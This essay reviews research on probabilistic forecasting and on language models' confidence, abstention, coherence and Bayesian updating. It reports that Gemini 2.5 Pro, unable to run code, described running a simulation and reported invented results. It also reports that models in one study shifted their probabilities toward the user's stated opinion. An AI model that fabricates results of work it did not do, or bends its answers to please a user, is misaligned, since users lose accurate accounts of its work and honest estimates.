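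Suppose you will see two tosses of a fair coin and want to know whether both will be heads. Your credence starts at 1/4, so your uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, your credence falls to 0 and stays there, which gives a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it is heads, your credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, which gives a movement of (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as your initial uncertainty.

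The general result takes one line of algebra. If a person's credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

For a Bayesian, q equals p on average, so this quantity averages zero. It is positive on average if a forecaster's probabilities tend to move back towards 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. Individuals differed consistently in how much excess movement they showed. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

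Some of the excess could be noise, since someone who can't decide between 60% and 65% will move between them without learning anything. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise could explain the whole excess only if forecasts near 50% had a random error of about 13 points, which they find implausibly high. An error that large is more plausible if people form their estimates by sampling. Under the Bayesian sampler described earlier, a person who recalls ten cases afresh each time, with β equal to 1, would have a random error of about 13 points at 50%. A forecaster who relied on her last written figure would vary less. So the excess may mean that some forecasters gave their earlier figures too little weight.

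Atanasov and colleagues ran a similar test and found that people who made small changes to their forecasts came close to the Bayesian standard, while those who made large ones moved far too much. This seems to conflict with their finding that slightly larger changes would have improved the final forecasts. The explanation may be that some people neglect their earlier evidence. According to Augenblick and Rabin, such people move too much yet end up less certain than they should be.

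The test can also detect a failure that a calibration check would miss. Suppose a forecaster sees a new poll each day, and each poll has a 75% chance of favouring the eventual winner. Every day she gives 75% to whichever candidate leads the latest poll. She is perfectly calibrated, because the candidates she favours win 75% of the time. But she ignores her earlier forecasts, so her credence in each candidate keeps jumping between 25% and 75% and she never becomes more certain.

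Passing the test is weaker evidence about how someone reasons. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed, moving only about 5% too much across more than 286,000 sports events, but each price combines many people's bets.

### An hour of training

The project gave about an hour of training to roughly half of its forecasters, chosen at random. This was the closest the tournament came to an experiment on probabilistic reasoning. Forecasters learned to find comparable past cases and calculate how often an event had occurred in them, to combine conflicting sources, for example by averaging the probabilities each implied, and to update their forecasts on new information. Atanasov and colleagues report that training made people about 8–10% more accurate in each of the four seasons.

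Trained forecasters also made changes that were 12% smaller on average, although the training hadn't told them to. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. This estimate needs caution because the project randomly assigned training, but not the size of people's changes. A plausible explanation is that trained people started from the frequency of similar events and so gave less weight to the latest news. If so, a number helped produce their forecasts, probably as an outright belief about a probability. For example, a forecaster might learn that 10% of comparable leaders lost office within a year, start from 10% and adjust it for the current case.

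But the training covered several things at once, and the untrained group also had to give percentages. So the results show that people can learn to forecast better, but not how much writing down numbers contributes. To find that out, researchers could ask one group to write probabilities throughout its deliberations and another to reason in words and give a figure only at the end. They could also apply the first test for inferential work directly to the written number, by secretly changing the record of a person's last forecast from 30% to 40% and seeing whether her next forecast moved too.

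### Multiplying through a chain of steps

Written probabilities clearly contribute to reasoning when someone calculates with them. Suppose a plan has six steps that must all succeed, and each has a 0.8 chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the plan succeeds is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If one of the figures falls to 0.4, the result halves to 0.13. Without the calculation, people might not notice that the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

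The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that breaking an event into a chain of stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make the event look too improbable. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The wiki page *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implies no more than about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

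The first part of Yudkowsky's charge is that people don't properly take into account that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate is certain to pass every stage, while a weak one has a 60% chance at each. Before the contest starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 80%, and using that figure for all six stages gives a 26% chance of passing them all. But a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong. The chance of passing the second stage after passing the first is 85%, and the chance of passing the sixth after passing the first five is 97%. The correct chance of passing all six is 52%, twice the first answer.

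Yudkowsky also objects that people overlook other routes to the same result, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. *Cognitive uncertainty* discusses this second tendency, which resembles the pull towards 50% described earlier. If each of six steps really has a 95% chance, the plan has a 74% chance of success, but someone who lowers each figure to 80% will again get 26%. They could make the answer as low as they liked by adding more steps and underestimating those too. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method at all.

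One of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his figures already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter. He admits that it is hard to fully imagine how surprising a series of successes would be, and counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks that listing the steps makes people consider what could go wrong, and notes that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the proportions of customers who complete each step towards a purchase.

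Kaufman is right that the rule is sound, because the probability that several things all happen always equals the product of their probabilities, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The dispute is about whether people can supply good enough figures. Guessing the final probability directly is also biased. If people's answers are pulled towards 50% as the Bayesian sampler predicts, then with ten recalled cases and β equal to 1, they will on average judge a step with a true probability of 80% to be 75% likely. Multiplying six such figures gives about 18% instead of the correct 26%, while a direct guess would average about 30%. Because the two methods err in opposite directions here, it makes sense to use both and investigate a large difference.

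The opposite trick is just as easy. Someone who lists six independent ways an event could happen, and gives each a 20% chance, will conclude the event is 74% likely. Neither side has enough cases to show which error is more common in practice. Kaufman himself says many more examples would be needed to settle whether breaking a forecast into steps usually helps.

A chain can also fail the fourth test for inferential work if a person has already reached her conclusion and picks steps and figures to fit it. To guard against this, Kaufman decided before building his model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up for cryonics.

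### Is the precision false?

A more basic objection is that a made-up number adds only an appearance of rigour to someone's reasoning. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and says that the analyst is relying on gut feeling. They also cite John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities worthless unless they came from plenty of reliable data. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser 2017) describes a related worry that exact figures might bias analysts or the people who act on their advice.

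The rounding study answers part of this objection. Greater conviction is informative if the things people are more convinced of happen more often. But the gain in accuracy can be small. Suppose a forecaster's 60% and 70% predictions are perfectly calibrated and she makes equally many of each. Replacing them all with 65% would worsen her average Brier score by only about 1%, from 0.225 to 0.2275.

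The objection also applies more to some people than others. For untrained people who worked alone, rounding forecasts to seven equal ranges made almost no difference on the median question. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, presumably because some people had been too certain. In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, accepts that concerns about false precision "can be real", but says that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

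The tournament's questions had clear answers, and people made their forecasts on average 76 days before the questions closed. Its results therefore provide little evidence about estimates like Kaufman's, which nobody can check for decades. Multiplying probabilities also compounds the uncertainty. If each of the six steps could reasonably have a probability anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the result could be anywhere from 12% to 53%, a range that the single figure of 26% doesn't show.

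But even an invented number can expose a mistake. Kaufman gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance her country will go to war, a 50% chance it will go to war with Russia, and a 50% chance it will go to war with China. These figures are consistent only if any war would be against both countries. If she had called each possibility "fairly likely", she might never have noticed the inconsistency.

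## Internal and stated confidence in language models

A forecaster's written probability may not match how confident she is, and nobody can observe her confidence directly. Researchers can examine many language models more closely, because they can record and alter the numbers a model computes. But researchers use "confidence" to mean at least three different things.

Token probability is the probability a model gives to the next piece of text. A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text, and internal confidence is a state in those activations that tracks how likely the model's answer is to be right. A stated probability is one the model writes out, such as "95%". Researchers also call it verbal confidence when it concerns the model's own answer.

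Suppose a user asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model might give "Yes" a token probability of 0.70. Its activations might be in a state where its answers are right 90% of the time. If the user then asks how confident it is, it might write "95%". The token probability is lower than the other two figures partly because the model could also have begun its answer with "Absolutely" or "Probably".

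When a language model writes that it is 95% confident, the figure "95" has its own token probability. If the model assigns 0.4 to "95" and 0.3 to "90", it may write a different figure the next time even though the model has not changed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats written probabilities and token probabilities as separate sources of information.

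Token probabilities also depend on what the model's training rewards. If the chance of rain is 70% and a user insists on a yes or no, a model trained to give the most likely answer should say "Yes" every time, so the token probability of "Yes" should be close to 1. For this kind of reason, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that token probabilities are a poor guide to the probabilities of events, and that a model should state the probability in its answer. That may give users a better estimate, but the model may still have reached its answer without using the number.

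### Is any of these a credence?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident. They think researchers usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty and recognize that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, understood as states that help cause behaviour, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the usual ways of measuring such credences may not work.

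If researchers ask a model how confident it is, the figure it writes depends partly on chance. They can instead ask it a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*, and infer a credence of 95% if it names Fincher 95 times. But the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the output is. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, a model that says "Yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 will say it 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and leaving every token available. Even then, they say, we would need a reason to think the spread of answers reflects a credence.

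Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because they apply to pieces of text, while credences concern propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed a film, and it gives 0.70 to "Yes", 0.05 to "Absolutely", 0.08 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.05 to irrelevant words. If we count only "Yes", its credence that he directed the film is 70%. If we add "Absolutely", it is 75%. If we then exclude everything but clear affirmations and denials, it is 0.75/0.83, or about 90%. None of these methods accounts for "Probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence. Rewording the question can also change all the figures.

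These objections work against any formula that claims to give a model's exact credence, but they are less damaging to using token probabilities as a rough guide. Bets are also an imperfect measure of human credences, as Sophia's refusal to bet 520,000 euros showed, but they still provide some evidence. If the probability of "Yes" rises and falls with a state that guides the model's behaviour, it can be evidence of that state even if it doesn't equal it.

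Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, they propose an account of credence that relies only on token probabilities. They see a different obstacle to saying that models have beliefs. A false belief is defective, but a model trained only to predict text is supposed to match the text, true or not. If most of the text repeated a myth, the model would be meeting its training goal by repeating it. They argue that later training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, so a chatbot might have beliefs even if the model it was built from had none.

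Whether or not we call a state a belief, we have to find out whether the model uses it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that reads information from a model's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones better than chance. As Keeling and Street point out, this doesn't show that the model has degrees of confidence, or even that the states the probe reads are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model should use it. The last requirement resembles the first test for inferential work. To check it, researchers have to change the state and see what the model does.

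### Deciding whether to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain (decline to answer). They used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. The models had to reply with a single number and no reasoning.

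In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen answer, corrected using a separate set of questions. GPT-4o's probabilities were much too extreme, so the correction turned odds of 99 to 1 between two answers into about 3 to 1. In a separate run, they also showed each model its own answer and asked for a verbal rating, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

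In the second phase, the models could choose a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence in the first phase had been lower. At a confidence of about 77%, it abstained half the time. Abstention declined gradually as confidence rose, with ten more points of confidence reducing the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points.

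Confidence had about ten times as much effect on the model's behavior as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. This makes it less likely that the model was responding to one of those factors instead. Confidence alone was still far from a complete explanation, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction.

In the third phase, the researchers intervened on a different model, Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions on which it had been confident and over 25 on which it had not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the activations on new questions to raise the model's confidence, or subtract to lower it.

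Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Some drop is to be expected, since the high-confidence push led it to answer many questions it would otherwise have avoided.

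### What did the steering change?

The experiment shows that something in the activations affects abstention. It is less clear that this is confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vectors from the abstention task itself. They ranked questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. These averaged 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The vector therefore separates questions the model was clearly going to answer from those on which it nearly abstained. Adding it might make the model more confident, or just less inclined to choose the option to abstain.

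Kumaran and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be applied. A harder test would be to build the vector from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, and see whether it changed abstention in the second phase.

They tried to separate the possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate step. Steering could change the model's confidence, or it could change the policy by which a given level of confidence leads to abstention. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to changed confidence and 26.2% to changed policy. These are not exact shares of a whole. On the scale they used, the total effect was 0.82, but the separate estimates of the effects through confidence, through policy and by any other route were 0.55, 0.22 and 0.32, which add up to 1.09.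 (The mathematics of yes-or-no outcomes causes this mismatch.)

The analysis assumes that steering changes confidence, which then changes abstention, and that no unmeasured factor distorts the relationship. The experimenters controlled the steering, but they didn't change confidence separately from anything else the steering might have altered. If steering made the model more confident and, separately, more willing to answer, the added confidence could wrongly appear to have caused the added willingness.

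The measure of confidence makes this worse. It was again the gap between the best answer's probability and that of abstaining. Gemma always gave whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when that gap was negative. Saying that steering reduced abstention by increasing the gap therefore comes close to restating the result. This makes the 67% weak evidence that the model first forms a degree of confidence and then uses it to decide whether to abstain.

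The fourth phase gives better evidence of this. Kumaran and colleagues set a threshold, varied it from 0 to 100%, and told the models to abstain if their confidence was below it. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold did. So GPT-4o could use the same confidence under different instructions, which is part of what the third test for inferential work requires. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have abstained only once the threshold passed 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

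Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence predicted abstention in Gemma, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. Gemma rarely abstained under the original instructions for the fourth phase, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore apply to models that can be induced to abstain. All of these models are well behind the strongest models of 2026, and they answered without a reasoning trace.

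### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after they controlled for token probabilities. This held even though verbal confidence was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so a model's verbal rating can't be just a readout of its token probabilities.

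In a companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how such a rating arises. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence, then altered its activations at different points in the text. Changes at the line break just after the answer had a large effect on the rating, while changes at the last token before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect.

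The state at the line break appears to contain information about the rating as well as the answer. When the researchers copied this state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the second rating fell, though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had much less effect, so the fall wasn't mainly due to the disruption from copying.

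The researchers also prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer when it gave its rating. This made almost no difference, which suggests that the model had already assessed the answer. A language model of this kind can't use later text when processing earlier text, so its state at the line break must have formed before it reached the request for a rating. Token probabilities for the answer explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the state after the answer explained 38%.

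The fourth test requires that the reasoner has not already settled on the conclusion, so timing matters. If the model answers "David Fincher" and then writes "95%", the figure draws on a state that didn't exist when the model produced the name. Even if the 95% is accurate and comes from a real assessment of the answer, it can't have helped produce that answer. Waltraud's late confidence in Hinz failed this test for the same reason.

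The state could still affect what the model does next, such as whether it checks its answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the state helps the model detect errors.

In the abstention study, the activations just before the answer did contain information about the later verbal rating, which may seem to conflict with this account. One possible reason is that multiple-choice questions list all the answers in advance, so the model can assess them before choosing. The information was almost absent until the model had processed the options. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In the trivia experiment, the activations before the answer also contained a weak trace of the rating, but changing those activations did not change the rating.

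Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers. In Magistral, copying the model's internal state after the answer again transferred confidence from one question to another. But erasing that state alone had little effect, apparently because information about confidence was also spread through the trace.

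### Before and after reasoning

Before a model starts reasoning at length about a problem, it can give its confidence that it will solve it, and after it finishes, its confidence that it has. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in six out of ten attempts. Before it begins an attempt, its confidence that it will succeed should be 60%. Once it has finished, it can take account of how that attempt went, and might reasonably be 95% confident after a clean derivation and 10% confident after one that ended in a contradiction.

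Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to estimate its chance of being right before it reasons, and again after it answers. They collect several attempts at each problem. They reward the first estimate for being close to the proportion of attempts that are correct, and the second for being close to 1 if that attempt's answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. If they used the proportion for both estimates, a model that solved a problem in 60% of attempts would learn to give 60% after every attempt, whether its derivation was clean or contained a contradiction.

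On one set of maths problems, this method made the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model 52.5% smaller than the best single-estimate method did. Finlay and colleagues also report good calibration with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Confidence can therefore rise from 60% to 95% without inconsistency. But if the earlier and later figures are both well calibrated, the later ones should average 60% over many attempts at the same problem, which is the martingale property again.

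The first estimate also has an advantage over verbal confidence given after the answer. Because the model writes it before reasoning, it could influence that reasoning, for example by leading the model to check a difficult problem more carefully. Training the estimate to be accurate doesn't ensure that it does. Researchers could test this by replacing a written 60% with 95% and seeing whether the reasoning that follows becomes less careful.

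### From abstaining to inferring

The abstention experiments are good evidence that some internal state related to confidence governs whether a model answers. A decision can be the conclusion of reasoning, as when Waltraud chose Saturday by combining her confidence about Hinz with her other beliefs and her wish to see her friends. But a rule for abstaining only needs to compare one quantity with a threshold, as a thermostat does, and a thermostat also responds correctly when someone changes the setting.

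For a model to use its confidence in reasoning, its confidence in one claim would have to affect its confidence in another. Suppose a model is certain that Fincher alone directed *Seven*, and 90% confident that he directed *Fight Club*. It should then be 90% confident that the same person directed both films. If researchers lowered its internal confidence about *Fight Club* to 60% without changing anything else, its confidence that the two films had the same director should also fall to 60%. If the model only became more likely to decline the question, its confidence would be affecting whether it answered but not what it concluded.

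## Coherence and updating of language models' probabilities

A model that is 90% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should be 10% confident that he didn't. If it then reads that the credits name someone else, its confidence that he did should fall by an amount that depends on the report's reliability. A model can break both requirements even if its probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration tests compare a model's answers to one form of question with the facts, so they don't show whether its answers to other forms would be consistent with those.

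### Does incoherence rule out credences?

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and it answered 35%. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely China was not to do so, and it answered 88%. The first answer suggests a credence of 0.35 in a blockade or quarantine, and the second suggests 0.12. A credence should carry over from one question to another about the same event. If the model's figure depends on the wording, it fails the third test for inferential work, and the two answers may not come from a single state.

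But people are incoherent too. The doctor who recalled ten cases for each question gave probabilities totaling 108% to three exclusive possibilities, yet she could still have credences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the similar point that an AI agent's stated probabilities may truthfully express its beliefs even if those beliefs break the probability axioms.

If a model's answers scatter around a steady value rather than depending mostly on how the question is worded, that value could be a credence. The same is true of people who draw on a few remembered cases.

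### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that language models are bound to be incoherent because of how they produce text. When a user asks for a probability, the model predicts which probability statement is likely to come next, which is a different task from estimating how likely the event is.

Suppose a model treats three views of an election as equally plausible. Ann and Bob can't both win.

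| | Ann wins | Bob wins | Ann or Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Second view | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Third view | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Most common figure | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 23.3% | 23.3% | 46.7% |

Each view is coherent, but a program that always picks the model's likeliest answer will write 30%, 30% and 40%, though the first two figures should add up to the third. If the program instead picks at random according to the model's probabilities, with each question in a separate conversation, the answers will add up only 44% of the time. The averages are coherent, but choosing a likely next word doesn't calculate an average.

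The argument assumes that the model is uncertain which probability to write, and that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning they reflect how likely the propositions are, however the user words them. Goldstein accepts that the result might not apply to a model within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. We might then have to attribute beliefs to the model only for the length of that conversation.

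This is a strong argument that a model is not ideally rational, but almost any random variation in someone's answers would show the same about them. It would also apply to the doctor who recalls ten patients, whom no one assumed to be ideally rational. A model can have a stable credence even if what it writes varies randomly.

Goldstein replies that probabilities inside the model can't be beliefs either, and applies this to Hofweber and colleagues' proposal to derive credences from token probabilities. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, he says, whereas a language model's output depends only on which words are probable. But the network could compute those probabilities by combining something like a belief with something like a goal, and we can't rule this out by looking only at the last step.

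If random choice of words caused most of the incoherence, reading the token probabilities directly should remove most of it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, read these probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. For each of 160 items, exactly one of three labels applied. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the model in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not.

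The token probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" on both questions. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average error was 0.122. Random choice can't explain most of this model's incoherence, because the error was larger for the token probabilities, which involve no random choice. They lack the semantic coherence that Goldstein assumes, which is a more serious problem than random choice for anyone who wants to treat them as credences.

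Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Its answers were off by 0.064, about five times what variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, which is too high, like the doctor's 108%.

### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on questions adapted from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules. An event and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 100%, a broader event can't be less probable than a narrower one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three in separate conversations:

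| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

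For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the researchers asked the same questions within one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They also fell for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode.

The first result is less serious than it sounds, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation. Answers of 50% and 51% to a question and its negation would count as much as 35% and 88%. They also let the program choose words with some randomness, which would produce many small deviations. One pair of questions asked whether courts would "block" some voting restrictions and whether they would "strike down" the same ones. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so different answers needn't be incoherent. The 20-point gap for Donbass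 is harder to explain in these ways.

The second result shows that a model can apply a rule of probability, but not that the probabilities it gives are settled opinions. Once it has written 35% for a blockade, it can get the probability of no blockade by subtracting from 100%. If another conversation started with 20%, the model's other answers could be just as coherent with that figure. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models lack a persistent representation shared between conversations, which fits Goldstein's idea that any beliefs models have may last only as long as a conversation.

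### Updating with and without reasoning

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a game of 20 Questions, a model tried to identify one of 40 animals. The researchers had no correct probabilities to compare against, so they used the model's own judgments. They asked the model how likely each animal was to produce each answer so far, then multiplied those probabilities. If the model gives an otter a 0.9 chance of fitting each of three answers, the product is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The researchers rescaled the products for all the animals to add up to 1, then compared the results with the model's direct judgments of how well each animal fitted all the answers together.

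The second task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. Each of five invented worlds contains eight kinds of protein, and the model has to identify a protein's kind from up to six experiments. It receives the prior probability of each kind and the exact rules by which proteins produce results.

In a small example with four proteins, all equally probable at first, one experiment gave a reading of −1.4657. This reading was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two, so the correct probabilities are 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, as if the likelihood ratio had been less than 2. With reasoning, it calculated each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and got the exact answer.

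The five models that answered without reasoning all drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer on the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the ideal Bayesian did. Gemma's judgments in 20 Questions also stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or answers cut short when the model reached its output limit. Models often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

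In a harder version of ProteinWorld, a protein's properties depend on each other in complicated ways, so no formula gives the likelihoods. They are usually estimated with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random cases and counts how often each result occurs. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method without help. It couldn't run code, but it described running a simulation and reported the supposed results. The researchers then told it not to simulate, and later gave it a tool for running code. The table shows its answers in one example with four proteins.

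| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Near-exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

The zeros in the third column are especially harmful, because conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million random cases per protein and almost matched the near-exact answer. Not every model invented results. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to a rough calculation.

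These experiments show that a reasoning model can carry out Bayes' rule when it is given the numbers. But the model could treat "the prior is 25%" as a premise without having had any degree of confidence about the protein beforehand. The results from 20 Questions are better evidence about a model's own judgments, because the likelihoods came from the model. However, many of the questions, such as "Does it swim?", have a nearly certain answer for most animals, so much of the updating probably consists of ruling animals out.

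Filbry and colleagues also compared reasoning models with BED-LLM, a system that uses a model only for small judgments, such as whether an otter swims, and does the rest of the calculation in a separate program. The reasoning models identified animals about as well without this help. But they only had to choose good questions, so their success doesn't show whether they could have stated the right probabilities.

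### Studies that find inconsistency

Other researchers have checked whether models update as their own probabilities imply. According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), by Chacha Chen and colleagues, asks a model for its priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiplies them and measures how far the model's stated posterior is from the result. The measure, which Filbry and colleagues also used, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero for a perfect match and large if the model nearly rules out a hypothesis that its own figures make probable.

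Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ran a similar test on questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in different cultures. If a model gives a negotiation a 20% chance of success and rates a friendly remark as four times as likely in negotiations that succeed as in those that fail, the remark should raise its estimate to 50%, as the positive test raised the doctor's, and a model that gives 70% has updated too much.

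Some models updated their probabilities too much and others too little. When Atwell and colleagues added the user's opinion to the question, the models shifted towards that opinion. This usually increased the error of models that had updated too much, but sometimes accidentally brought those that had updated too little closer to the right answer. A posterior can therefore agree with Bayes' rule because two mistakes cancel out.

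*Martingale Score* tests whether a model's confidence changes predictably as it reasons. A second model, such as GPT-4o, reads the beginning and end of the reasoning and estimates how confident each sounds. The score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in confidence from the starting confidence. For a Bayesian, the expected slope is zero. If claims that start at 80% end at 84% on average, and claims that start at 20% end at 16%, the slope is 8/60, or about 0.13.

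The study covered forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and decisions on academic papers. Positive scores were common across models, prompts and subjects, which means that models tended to become more confident of whatever they had initially favoured. Human forecasters in the tournament made the opposite mistake, moving back towards 50% too often.

A positive score could arise without faulty reasoning. People usually write conclusions more firmly than opening remarks, and the second model might interpret the firmer tone as greater confidence. Or the first model might start out too cautious, so that good reasoning would make it more confident. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which fits poorly with the second explanation.

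Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property more directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in its context. The model's own answers gave it no new information about the world, so the probability of each option, averaged over many runs, should have stayed the same. Instead, it drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers supplied five answers that the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

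This drift may have little to do with the model's beliefs about the question. The instructions called for a list of answers and included an example in which the letters varied, so the model may have been adjusting to what such a list usually looks like. Kim and colleagues say the example affected only the format. They also point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

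*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) reports the worst results. The study used 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, mostly matched using discussions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Models rated each event's likelihood from 1 to 10, first without the news and then with it. Their ratings matched the average human forecast in going up, going down or staying the same only 22% to 35% of the time. Picking one of the three at random would match a third of the time.

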